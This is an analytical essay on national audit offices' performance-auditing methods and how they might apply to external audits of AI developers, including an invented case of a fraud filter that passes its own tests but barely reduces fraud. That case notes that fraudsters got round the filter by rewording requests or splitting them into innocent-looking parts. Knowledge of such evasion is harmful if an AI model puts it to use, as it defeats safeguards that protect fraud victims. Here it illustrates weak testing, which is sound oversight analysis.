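# Public-sector performance auditing as a model for external AI audits

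## What performance auditing is

A performance audit is an independent examination of whether a public programme or organisation works economically, efficiently and effectively. National audit offices, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States and the National Audit Office (NAO) in the United Kingdom, carry out these audits. In the UK they are usually called value-for-money audits. "Supreme audit institution" is the general term for a country's highest public audit body, which is independent of the government it audits.

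A performance auditor asks whether a public programme achieves its aims at a reasonable cost. A public body can fail at this even if its accounts are accurate and it obeys every rule. Suppose an agency spends £12 million on training courses for unemployed people. It may record the spending correctly and put every contract through the proper tender, but a legislature still would not know whether anyone found a job because of the courses.

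A performance auditor examines how well programmes and institutions work and whether they could be improved, analyses the causes of any shortfall, and recommends changes. Public-sector auditors also carry out financial and compliance audits. The standard definitions of all three come from *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), published by the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the worldwide association of audit offices. In a financial audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a body's financial information follows the applicable reporting rules and is free from material misstatement, meaning fraud or error large enough to matter. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a body's activities, transactions and information comply with the rules that govern it, such as laws, budget resolutions, codes or agreed terms. An audit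 office can combine all three kinds of audit in one piece of work.

GAO's standards, unlike INTOSAI's, have no separate category for compliance audits. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, includes compliance with laws and contracts among the objectives that a performance audit may have, alongside programme results, internal controls and the analysis of possible future events. An American performance audit can therefore include a good deal of work that INTOSAI would class as compliance.

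### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Principles* (2019) gives the usual definitions of the three terms. Economy means keeping the cost of resources down while still getting them on time and in the right quantity and quality. Efficiency means getting the most out of those resources, so it relates what goes in to what comes out. Effectiveness means meeting the objectives and achieving the intended results. Distinguishing outputs from outcomes helps to keep these terms apart. An output is what a programme directly produces, such as a completed course, and an outcome is the change that follows, such as a job.

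The training agency, with invented figures, shows how the three can diverge. Of its £12 million, the agency spends £8 million on 200,000 hours of teaching at £40 an hour and £4 million on rooms, materials and administration. Over the year, 6,000 people finish a course. The programme's legal purpose is to move people into work who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. The ministry in charge has turned that purpose into a target that half of those who finish should have a job a year later.

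The agency does well on economy. Teachers of the same quality cost £46 an hour elsewhere, so it has saved £1.2 million on its main input.

It also does well on efficiency. Each completed course costs £2,000, against £2,400 in similar schemes. Cheaper teaching accounts for £200 of that £400 gap (£1.2 million spread over 6,000 people). The other £200 comes from fuller classes and fewer dropouts, which is a gain in output from the same resources.

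Then the auditor turns to effectiveness. A year later 52% of the 6,000 have a job, so the agency has hit its target. But the courses had twice as many applicants as places, and the agency allocated the places by lottery. Among the 6,000 who lost the lottery, 51% have a job. The difference is one percentage point, or about 60 people, which works out at £200,000 for each additional person in work. With groups of this size, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the programme fails on effectiveness.

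GAO's *GAGAS Performance Audits* (2021), a discussion paper for auditors (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards), counts a programme that meets its objectives as effective only if auditors can establish that it caused, or contributed to, the result. In one of the paper's examples, a housing voucher scheme, auditors might compare recipients' later economic fortunes with those of similar people who received no voucher. In another, an after-school reading programme, they might compare pupils' reading levels with their levels before they joined. The second design is much weaker, because most children read better after a year whether or not they attend a programme. Even under GAO's definition, then, the strength of an effectiveness finding depends heavily on what comparison the auditor could make.

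GAO adds two concepts to the usual three, saying that public services should also be ethical and equitable. An auditor of the training agency might look for conflicts of interest in its contracts, or ask whether applicants in rural areas had a fair chance of a place. Auditors use their professional judgement to decide which of the five to pursue.

In principle, the auditor takes the programme's aims as given. The *National Audit Act 1983*, which governs this work in the UK, does not entitle the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, to question the merits of a public body's policy objectives. INTOSAI puts the legislature's intentions and decisions off limits, but lets auditors examine whether defects in a law, or in how officials carried it out, stopped the objectives from being met. The auditor in the example could therefore report that the courses put almost nobody into work,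 and could trace the failure to badly drawn eligibility rules, but would leave others to argue about whether the state should try to reduce unemployment. The boundary is looser in the US, where GAO's list of possible audit objectives includes analysing the advantages and disadvantages of policy or legislative proposals.

### The three parties, and who speaks first

Every public-sector audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users. The responsible party is accountable for the matter under examination, for the information about it, or for acting on the recommendations. The intended users are the people the auditor writes the report for, typically a legislature, an oversight body or the public.

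In a performance audit, several parties often share the role of responsible party. INTOSAI notes that some may have caused a problem, others may be able to fix it, and others may only hold the evidence. For the training programme, these could be the agency that runs the courses, the ministry that chose the target and the tax office, which has employment records. A responsible party can also be an intended user of the audit, but it will rarely be the only one. This is a large part of the difference between an audit and consultancy, where the client is usually the only reader who matters. The auditor may also recommend changes but must not take over management's decisions.

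An audit can be an attestation engagement or a direct reporting engagement. In an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures its own performance against the criteria (the benchmarks for the audit) and presents the result. The auditor then gathers enough evidence to say whether users can rely on it. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor selects the subject and the criteria, measures performance and reports the result, with no prior statement to check. According to INTOSAI, financial audits are always attestation engagements, because they start from accounts the audited body prepared. Compliance audits can take either form, or both at once. Performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements.

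The choice between attestation and direct reporting can change what an audit finds. Suppose the training agency publishes a statement that 52% of its trainees were in work after a year, and asks an auditor to attest to it. The auditor checks the records and confirms the figure, but the users of the report learn nothing about whether the courses work. An auditor reporting directly could have looked at the people who lost the lottery. Attestation is only as informative as the statement the responsible party chose or was required to make. This limitation matters less in financial reporting, where rules prescribe the contents of accounts in great detail. Few public programmes face comparable rules for reporting their results.

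A drawback of direct reporting is that the reader gets a less standardized report. Readers of a financial audit report know roughly what the opinion will look like. INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states positively that the subject does or does not comply. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they have found nothing to suggest that it doesn't comply. Performance auditors often use neither formula, and INTOSAI does not normally expect them to give an overall opinion on a body's economy, efficiency and effectiveness. They have to earn the reader's confidence by setting out the questions, criteria, evidence and reasoning behind each conclusion.

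Auditors can sometimes choose whether to treat a job as an attestation engagement or a performance audit. GAO gives the example of checking whether an agency's performance measures are reliable, which auditors can do under either set of standards. There are three types of American attestation engagement. An examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and a review gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out steps that the parties have specified and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

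### From vouchers to programmes

Auditors did not always ask about results. Congress created GAO in 1921, as the General Accounting Office, to check how the executive branch was spending appropriated money. *The Evolution of the General Accounting Office* (Havens, 1990) divides the agency's history from then on into three eras. In the first, which lasted until the end of the Second World War, clerks checked individual payment vouchers against an elaborate set of rules. Officially, GAO judged only whether payments were legal, not whether they were wise. In practice, the first Comptroller General, as the head of GAO is called, thought much of Roosevelt's New Deal was wasteful, and GAO's questions sometimes went beyond legality. For example, it asked the Interior Department how it meant to use a camera it had bought.

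The method could not keep up with wartime volume. In 1945 GAO had a staff of more than 14,000 and still reported a backlog of 35 million vouchers. In 1947 its head agreed with the Treasury and the Budget Bureau that departments would check their own vouchers, while GAO would prescribe accounting principles and examine whether the departments' financial controls were adequate. Congress wrote this division of labour into law in 1950. Professional accountants replaced the clerks, and by 1954 the staff had shrunk to about 6,000.

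GAO began evaluating programmes under Elmer Staats, an economist from the Budget Bureau who took over in 1966. A year later Congress required GAO to review the effectiveness of the federal poverty programmes. This was its first major evaluation, and it reported in 1969 with the help of outside consultants. Laws passed in 1970 and 1974 gave the new role a basis in statute. Havens, who was a senior GAO official, regards the poverty review as proof that auditors could take on politically sensitive programmes without great risk to the institution, provided they worked carefully. This is the office's own view of its success, but Congress did keep widening the mandate. GAO took its present name only in 2004, decades after its work had changed.

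The idea spread internationally in the same period. At a congress in Lima in October, INTOSAI's members adopted *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a founding statement on public audit. It describes the audit of legality and regularity as the traditional task of a supreme audit institution, and performance audit as "equally important". In Britain, NAO's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016) traces the explicit legal power for value-for-money work to the *National Audit Act 1983*. Besides government departments, the Act covers certain other public bodies if they get more than half their income from public funds. The power depends on public funding, so it does not cover a company financed by private capital.

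### The standards and how far they bind

INTOSAI publishes its standards as numbered ISSAIs (International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions). ISSAI 100 contains the principles common to all public-sector audits, including the three audit types and the three parties. ISSAI 300 adapts those principles to performance auditing and defines economy, efficiency and effectiveness. ISSAI 3000 contains what INTOSAI (2025) describes as requirements for professional practice, followed by explanations.

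The present version of ISSAI 100 dates from 2013. INTOSAI later added supplements on auditors' competence and on quality management, and the quality management changes took effect on 1 January 2025. INTOSAI also rewrote ISSAI 300 in 2013 and made editorial changes to it in 2019. Members endorsed ISSAI 3000 in 2016, and its current version is INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019).

These standards bind an audit office only to the extent that it declares it follows them. INTOSAI states that the principles do not override national laws or mandates. An office may write its own standards and describe them as based on the ISSAIs, but only if they fully comply with all the relevant principles. If it adopts the ISSAIs outright instead, its auditors must follow every one that is relevant to the audit.

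The Yellow Book has more legal force. Federal statutes require inspectors general, the auditors inside US government agencies, to follow it, and also require it for audits of state and local governments and non-profit organisations that receive federal awards. Contracts and grant agreements often require it too, and many audit organisations in the United States and abroad follow it voluntarily. Where a rule in the GAO text says "must", auditors have to follow it whenever it is relevant. Where a rule says "should", they can depart from it only in rare circumstances, and they have to document their reasons and find another way to achieve the rule's purpose.

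The 2024 revision applies to performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Its main change requires audit organisations to identify risks to the quality of their own work and design responses to them. They had to have that system in place by the same date, and GAO says they should complete a first evaluation of it by 15 December 2026. An organisation that neglects this can receive a failing grade when outside auditors review its work, according to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2025), a set of answers to auditors' questions about the new rules.

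INTOSAI and GAO wrote all of this for public bodies and public money, so it applies to companies that build advanced AI only by analogy. An external AI audit is an assessment of an AI developer's systems or practices by people outside the company, using non-public information. Governments want such audits because much of what they know about the risks of an advanced model comes from the company that built it. Companies want them because customers, investors and regulators have good reason to discount a developer's account of its own safety.

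## How an audit reaches a finding, and what it would judge at an AI developer

A performance auditor starts with a topic, turns it into a question, decides what good performance would look like, and gathers evidence of what happened. The gap between good performance and what happened becomes a finding. Auditors often go back and narrow the question when they discover that the data they need do not exist. The most detailed practical guide is the INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), which staff from GAO, the NAO and the Norwegian audit office helped write.

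### Topic and question

Audit offices mostly choose their own topics. They look for public complaints, fast-growing budgets and weaknesses that earlier audits exposed, and then rank the possible topics. In Zambia, each group of up to three auditors follows a sector all year to identify topics. Ministries and legislatures can suggest topics, but the office decides unless national law requires otherwise. A topic has to be important, fall within the office's mandate and be practical to audit with the skills and data available. Auditors judge importance by more than the money involved, and call something material if knowing about it would probably influence a decision that readers of the report have to make.

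The team then does a short preliminary study and picks an approach. In a result-oriented audit, it asks whether a programme met its objectives. In a problem-oriented audit, it starts from an acknowledged problem, such as a high number of road deaths, and looks for the causes. In a system-oriented audit, it asks whether management works properly, including who is responsible for what and whether anyone monitors the results. This approach is useful when nobody has clearly stated what the programme should achieve. Auditors can also combine the three.

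The wording of an audit question can prejudge the answer. The INTOSAI Development Initiative wants audit objectives to be neutral about policy. In one of its examples, an auditor examining a government's response to a tsunami should ask how far the government's systems allowed a response that was fast and appropriate enough. Asking whether the government could have taken additional steps would presuppose that the response was poor.

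Auditors also have to decide what to leave out. When the NAO audited the rapid expansion of England's academy schools in 2012, there was little trend data on how schools had performed since joining the academy programme. The NAO examined how the education department had managed, funded and overseen the expansion, and left exam results for later work.

### Criteria and evidence

Criteria can come from laws, technical standards, contracts, expert opinion, the record of similar bodies or the audited body's own goals. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, the part of the Yellow Book on planning and fieldwork, also allows auditors to use a programme's stated goals or develop additional criteria. A body can hardly object to being judged by its own goals, but it may set its internal standards low so that it can meet them. The INTOSAI Development Initiative tells auditors not to assume that meeting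 them means performing well. They should look for other benchmarks, or develop new criteria and ask independent experts to check them.

Auditors must discuss the criteria with the audited body, which may have a good reason why a benchmark doesn't fit. But the auditors make the final decision. If the two still disagree, the auditors can keep their criteria and explain why in the report.

Auditors gather evidence from interviews, documents, site visits, surveys, case files and statistics, and prefer to combine several of these. In a 2018 audit of Britain's packaging recycling scheme, for example, the team interviewed stakeholders, watched the regulator's compliance staff at work, read policy papers and analysed the national database of packaging waste. Auditors generally trust documents more than what people tell them, and must remember that people may behave differently when an auditor is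 watching.

They also have to test whether the data are reliable. If a figure comes from a computer system, GAO expects auditors to consider the controls over that system, such as limits on who can change a record. If the training agency's staff could quietly remove unemployed people from the list of finishers, they could raise its figure of 52% in work after a year without anyone finding work. An auditor who has established that the controls prevent this can check fewer individual records.

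### The four elements of a finding

Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, defines a finding as a determination about performance, favourable or unfavourable. The Yellow Book divides a finding into four elements: the criteria (what should be the case), the condition (what is the case), the cause (the reason for the difference) and the effect (the actual or potential consequence). Auditors develop each element as far as the audit's objectives require.

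For the training agency, the criterion is the programme's legal purpose, which is to get people into work who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. The condition is that 52% of those who took a course had a job, compared with 51% of those who lost the lottery for places. Suppose the auditor traces the cause to eligibility rules that favoured applicants who were likely to find work anyway. The effect is that the state spent £12 million for very little gain in employment.

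Cause is usually the hardest element to establish, and without a credible one the auditor can only guess at what to recommend. The lottery gives good evidence that the courses achieved little, but no evidence about why. To find out why, the auditor has to read the rules, look at who applied and talk to the people who ran the scheme.

### Audits of AI in government

Audit offices already examine AI, though only where governments use it. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch supreme audit institution, wrote a framework for auditing algorithms, from simple sets of rules to machine learning. It covers governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls. A year later the court applied the framework to nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the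 algorithm's performance and impact, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the court's staff, describes how the auditors reach a verdict. From documents and interviews, they rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk, starting from "high" where controls are ineffective and going lower only if the context or another safeguard justifies it. Finally, they decide whether the algorithm complies with the framework and, if it does not, whether to report a shortcoming to the minister. Failures tended to occur together. Where nobody properly monitored an algorithm's performance, the organisation often also had no evidence that it had reduced the risks in the model.

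The court wrote the criteria, so no ministry could pass by setting itself an easy test. But the court mainly judged controls. An algorithm bought to speed up benefit claims could meet every criterion and still not speed them up. In that respect, the Dutch audits are closer to compliance auditing than to the audit of the training agency.

Goals get more attention in a white paper by the audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Beckstrom, one of the Norwegian participants, suggests in his summary, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, that auditors begin by asking whether the agency had a clear goal for the system. He also describes the common mistake of testing a model on its training data. The model's score will then probably be too high, and it will do worse on new cases. The National Audit Office notes in its own account of the white paper that developers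 often optimise a numerical measure of performance and neglect transparency, fairness and compliance with the rules.

GAO published an AI accountability framework in 2021. The INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* describes its four parts, on governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with questions to ask, audit procedures and types of evidence to collect. The framework covers a system from design to use, so it includes checks for drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data.

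The broadest exercise so far is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. Twelve members compared how well their governments had prepared for AI, using more than 92 questions on nine topics. The offices concluded that governments were introducing AI faster than they could show what it achieved. Many countries reported productivity gains, but their indicators mostly measured efficiency and often left out service quality, model performance and risk. Some offices could not get answers to every question, so the comparison between countries is rough.

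All of this work concerns government bodies that buy, build or run AI. None of these offices audited a company that develops advanced models.

### A developer that passes its own tests

An invented example shows what the method could add. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, but the one in this example also covers fraud, which is common enough to measure. It commits the company to "substantially reduce" fraud carried out with its model. The main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with scams. Before each release, and every three months afterwards, staff must test the filter with 2,000 scam requests, and it must block at least 95% of them. The company has run every test on time, and the filter blocks 97%.

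To find out whether the filter reduces fraud, the auditor needs a comparison. The company introduced the filter in stages, which provides one. For eight weeks the filter ran on 2 million accounts, picked at random, while another 2 million went without it. Banks' fraud reports later led investigators to 1,240 accounts in the filtered group and 1,260 in the unfiltered group. A difference of 20 could easily be chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a 9% fall in fraud to a 6% rise, so a large reduction is very unlikely.

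The auditor then reads 200 conversations from the filtered accounts that fraudsters had used. In 170 of them, the user got the text anyway by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The company's test requests had all asked for the whole scam in a single message.

| Element | The finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The framework promises a substantial reduction in fraud. After consulting fraud specialists and hearing the company's views, the auditor took a fall of one quarter as the minimum. |
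| Condition | The filter passed every required test, but investigators linked almost as many filtered accounts to fraud as unfiltered ones (1,240 against 1,260). |
| Cause | The tests did not resemble the way fraudsters use the model, and nobody at the company had the job of comparing test results with real misuse. |
| Effect | In eight weeks, fraudsters used about 300 more accounts than they would have if the filter had met the criterion. Managers cited the test results when they opened the model to more users. |

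A compliance auditor reviewing the same company would report only that it ran all the tests its framework requires and that the filter exceeded the pass mark. This would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the filter works. In GAO's terms, the filter has a deficiency in design, meaning that it can operate exactly as intended and still miss its objective. An auditor who checks only whether staff put the control in place and applied it consistently will not find this kind of fault. A compliance check is still worth doing because some companies may skip their tests, and because it is much cheaper than a study of outcomes.

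### What two AI proposals would judge

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer should check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, but outsiders usually could not tell whether the companies followed them. The paper distinguishes these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The fraud filter would pass a compliance review, so its failure would be a matter for an adequacy review.

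A reviewer could grade each commitment as it stands, or turn the commitments into specific controls and check each with a yes or no. In one worked example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter. A company could do all of this and still have a safety case that is wrong.

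A third option comes closer to performance auditing. The reviewer would grade how mature a company's processes are, and the top grades can also depend on what those processes achieve. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, for example, the highest grade requires consistently accurate forecasts. But Homewood and colleagues think such grading probably goes beyond a compliance review.

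They acknowledge that a reviewer may wrongly clear a company and create a false sense of security. If commitments are vague enough, almost any behaviour satisfies them and the review becomes a box-ticking exercise. Their example is OpenAI's first safety framework, in which the company described its risk thresholds as speculative and open to further refinement. Companies could partly address this by writing firmer commitments that state what they will do if a particular condition arises.

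*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) takes financial auditing as its model. In what it calls a criterion audit, an independent auditor decides whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. The auditor could test the system directly, but the paper's procedures rely on checking evidence that the company submits, much as in an attestation engagement. One of the paper's reasons is that auditors who run the tests themselves may find it hard to judge their own work impartially. The authors all work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, and they disclose this interest.

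Lam and colleagues apply their method to a New York City law that requires bias audits of software used in hiring. The only content the law explicitly requires in an audit is an analysis of disparate impact, which compares how often the software favours candidates of different races and sexes. Lam and colleagues add criteria on governance and risk assessment because they doubt that a company can do the analysis well without them. But their criterion on the ratios between groups sets no minimum, and requires only that the company disclose the ratios for every disadvantaged group. The law does not require the software to pass the audit, or the company to correct any bias the audit finds. They acknowledge that their method can be only as good as the rules behind it.

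The company would therefore pass a criterion audit of its fraud filter if the law required developers only to test their filters and publish the results, but it could fail if the law required a measurable fall in fraud. Compliance auditing can assess outcomes if someone with authority has written them into the rules. Performance auditors can start from a programme's purpose even when the detailed rules don't specify an outcome, but neither proposal gives the auditor that freedom.

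### Money and rare disasters

Auditors can apply the standard of effectiveness to AI developers without much difficulty, at least for harms common enough to be counted. Economy and efficiency are less relevant. Public auditors look for waste because taxpayers have to pay, but if an AI company overpays for chips, its investors lose the money, and an outside safety auditor has little reason to care.

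Both concepts may have a narrower role in judging the resources a company gives to safety. Neither Homewood and colleagues nor Lam and colleagues propose this, so it is only an extension of public-sector practice. Since economy also covers the timing, quantity and quality of resources, an auditor could ask whether the safety team had enough staff, computing power and time to test properly before a release. Low spending is normally a good sign in a ministry, but unusually low spending on safety testing might be a warning sign at a developer.

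Efficiency is a harder criterion to apply. An auditor could compare how much different testing methods cost per serious flaw found, and recommend spending more on those with the lowest cost. But the cost per flaw also rises as a model gets safer, because there are fewer flaws left to find. A company that treated the figure as a target would have a reason to search for flaws that are easy to find.

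The more serious problem is that auditors have no record of outcomes for the worst harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a new safeguard would halve it. The chance of getting through five years with no catastrophe is about 95% without the safeguard and about 97.5% with it. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard works from five years without a catastrophe, and nobody would want to wait for a longer record.

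When public auditors have no outcomes to examine, they can review the management system or analyze what would happen under stated assumptions. At a developer, they could also have specialists attack the safeguards, or run a drill to see how staff respond to an incident. These methods can expose a bad safeguard, but they are much weaker as proof that a safeguard is good, because the auditor has to argue that success in the test would carry over to a real emergency. With the fraud filter, the bank reports showed that the company's test was misleading. For a filter against help with biological weapons, there would hopefully be no such reports, and the auditor might have only the 97% figure.

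### Who writes the criteria

Public auditors take a programme's objectives from law and policy. The NAO is not allowed to question the merits of those objectives, because they were set by elected politicians whom voters can remove. An auditor who overruled those politicians would be making a political decision without a mandate.

A developer's safety framework has no comparable authority behind it. The company decides which risks to cover, how much risk is acceptable and which tests count. If an AI auditor copied the NAO's restraint and did not question those choices, it would judge the company only by standards the company had set for itself. Governments also set themselves convenient targets, as the ministry did when it asked only that half of those who finished a course should have a job. But the auditor in that case could assess the results against the purpose in the statute, whereas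 a voluntary safety framework may have no equivalent source to consult.

The company can also change the text. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause its own development regardless of what its competitors did. One argument for such a change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on. A compliance reviewer could previously check whether Anthropic was prepared to pause on its own, but a reviewer working from the new text would have no such promise to test and could record full compliance.

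An auditor with the freedom that public auditors have could partly address this by judging the company against the version in force at the start of the period and reporting every later weakening as a finding in itself. They could also use outside benchmarks, as the INTOSAI Development Initiative advises when a body's own standards look too low. The obvious benchmark is what other developers do, but that may change. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released, so one company lowering its standard can give others a reason to lower theirs. Experts can advise on whether a safeguard works, but they have no special authority to decide how large a risk of catastrophe the public should bear. An AI auditor would need a law or a regulator's rule to set that criterion.

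## Who appoints, pays and admits the auditor

Besides writing easy criteria, an organisation that wants a flattering audit can pick a friendly auditor, cut the auditor's budget or withhold records. The law gives GAO and the NAO some protection against all three, whereas an outside auditor of an AI developer mostly depends on an agreement with the company.

### What the law protects

The President nominates the head of GAO, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The head serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can dismiss the head, and only by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty or permanent disability.

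In the UK, the monarch formally appoints the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) after a vote in the House of Commons. The Prime Minister proposes the candidate but needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention comes from the opposition. The head serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

The ban on second terms matters because an auditor who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative, reports that people in and around audit offices described this incentive. Several heads of audit offices added that those who appoint them may quietly expect loyalty afterwards.

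Control over an audit office's budget is another way to put pressure on it. A commission of MPs examines the NAO's budget and puts it to the House of Commons, so the ministries that the NAO audits do not control its funding. Most audit offices have less protection. In a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices cited by OECD/IDI, 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry and only 20% sent them straight to the legislature. Congress funds GAO through an annual spending bill, which limits the executive's influence over GAO but leaves it open to pressure from Congress.

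The NAO's head has full discretion over what to examine, but must consider suggestions from the Public Accounts Committee. GAO does much of its work at the request of Congress. It gives priority to requests from committee chairs and the most senior member of the other party on each committee, and the subject has to fall within that committee's remit. GAO briefs the requesters as the work proceeds, and they can delay publication for a short time. This makes GAO useful to its main readers, but gives politicians more influence over the agenda than they have at the NAO. OECD/IDI warn that legislators sometimes request audits to damage opponents, and recommend written rules that let the audit office decline.

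### Access to records, and to contractors

Both offices have a legal right to see the records of the bodies they audit. The NAO can require any document it reasonably needs for a value-for-money study, provided the audited body holds or controls it. If a federal agency refuses GAO's request, GAO can eventually sue. Some intelligence records are exempt, and the President or the White House budget director can block a suit by certifying that disclosing certain sensitive records would seriously impair the government's work.

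GAO has rarely gone to court. In 2002 it sued for records of the energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue.

Neither office can audit a private company simply because the company matters to the public, but both can trace public money into companies to some extent. Most large negotiated federal contracts let GAO examine the contractor's records that directly relate to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this limit to a drug company that had sold medicines to the government at fixed prices. It held that GAO could examine records of the direct costs of making the medicines, but not of the company's general spending on research, marketing and administration, except where the company had charged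 that spending to the contracts.

In the UK, the NAO's financial auditors have a right to see relevant documents held by government contractors and grant recipients. For value-for-money studies, the NAO also relies on access clauses in the contracts.

Several AI developers sell their models to government agencies, so GAO could in principle check what an agency paid and whether the company delivered. But under the reasoning in *Merck*, a contract to supply a chatbot would not let GAO examine the company's records of how it trained the model or tested it for dangerous abilities. A safety auditor would need those records most, and a legislature would have to pass a new law to give an auditor access to them.

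### How the protection can weaken

GAO's last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, finished a 15-year term at the end of 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since. A 1980 law requires a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the President. According to *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026), Republican leaders skipped the commission in November 2026. Republican staff gave some Democratic offices until eight the next morning to suggest names.

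On 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and the budget office disputes those findings. Rosenberg (2026) explains in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that only GAO may be able to sue over such violations. GAO has not yet sued. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the decision whether to sue will pass to someone who helped run the office that disputes GAO's findings.

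Ueland told senators that he was not a plant and that he had discussed the job little with the budget director, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* Republicans also have a point about the commission. Its members failed to agree the last two times, and each party sent the President its own list. But they had interviewed candidates first, about 20 in the round that ended with Dodaro. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reported that by 1 December a Senate committee had advanced the nomination but the full Senate had yet to vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was refusing to let it go through in a batch with other nominees.

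The long term protects a head from later pressure by the President, but it would also keep a badly chosen one in office until 2041.

GAO's budget has also been under threat. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting it by nearly half, but Congress did not enact the cut. The latest spending bill would give GAO nearly 6% more than in fiscal 2026, according to Heller (2026), *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

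Other countries' audit offices report similar trouble. The share with full and timely access to information fell from 70% in 2017 to less than half in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 44% reported interference in their budget process and 14% had no freedom to publish their reports. These figures are self-reported, so some offices may have understated or overstated their difficulties, but the survey's overall score for independence has now fallen three times in a row. When OECD/IDI asked 50 offices what strengthens their independence, informal factors such as professional norms and a good reputation made up 58% of the answers. A legislature that wrote GAO's protections into a law for AI auditors would therefore get only part of what has kept GAO independent.

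### Auditors whom AI companies let in

In the United States, the most prominent current arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in early December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so each company has to choose its auditor before it knows the standards. A company could sign a contract whose scope turns out to be too narrow, although the timing might do no harm if the auditors adapt quickly.

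Some outside evaluators already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its legal position, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank has no right to turn its examiners away.

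A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

These evaluators may well see more of a developer's daily work than a visiting GAO team would. They are also free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's assessors publish independently. But Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

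Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might help a rival catch up or a thief steal a model. But readers can't tell whether a deletion was necessary or just convenient for the company. In one report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Public auditors face a milder version of this problem with state secrets. A possible remedy is to give the full text to someone other than the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that boards and executives should receive unredacted reports, and in some cases regulators too.

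### Licensed verifiers

Government could also license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes this approach and sets it out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government would choose the safety outcomes, licensed organisations would compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies would opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. In theory, this is closer to performance auditing than a check on whether a company follows its own rules, because a public authority would choose the outcomes used as criteria.

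The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Congress has not passed it. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, the news site Transformer reported in December, so verifiers might still have to rely heavily on the developers' own rules.

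States have tried their own versions. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. A California bill that would have offered a liability shield failed.

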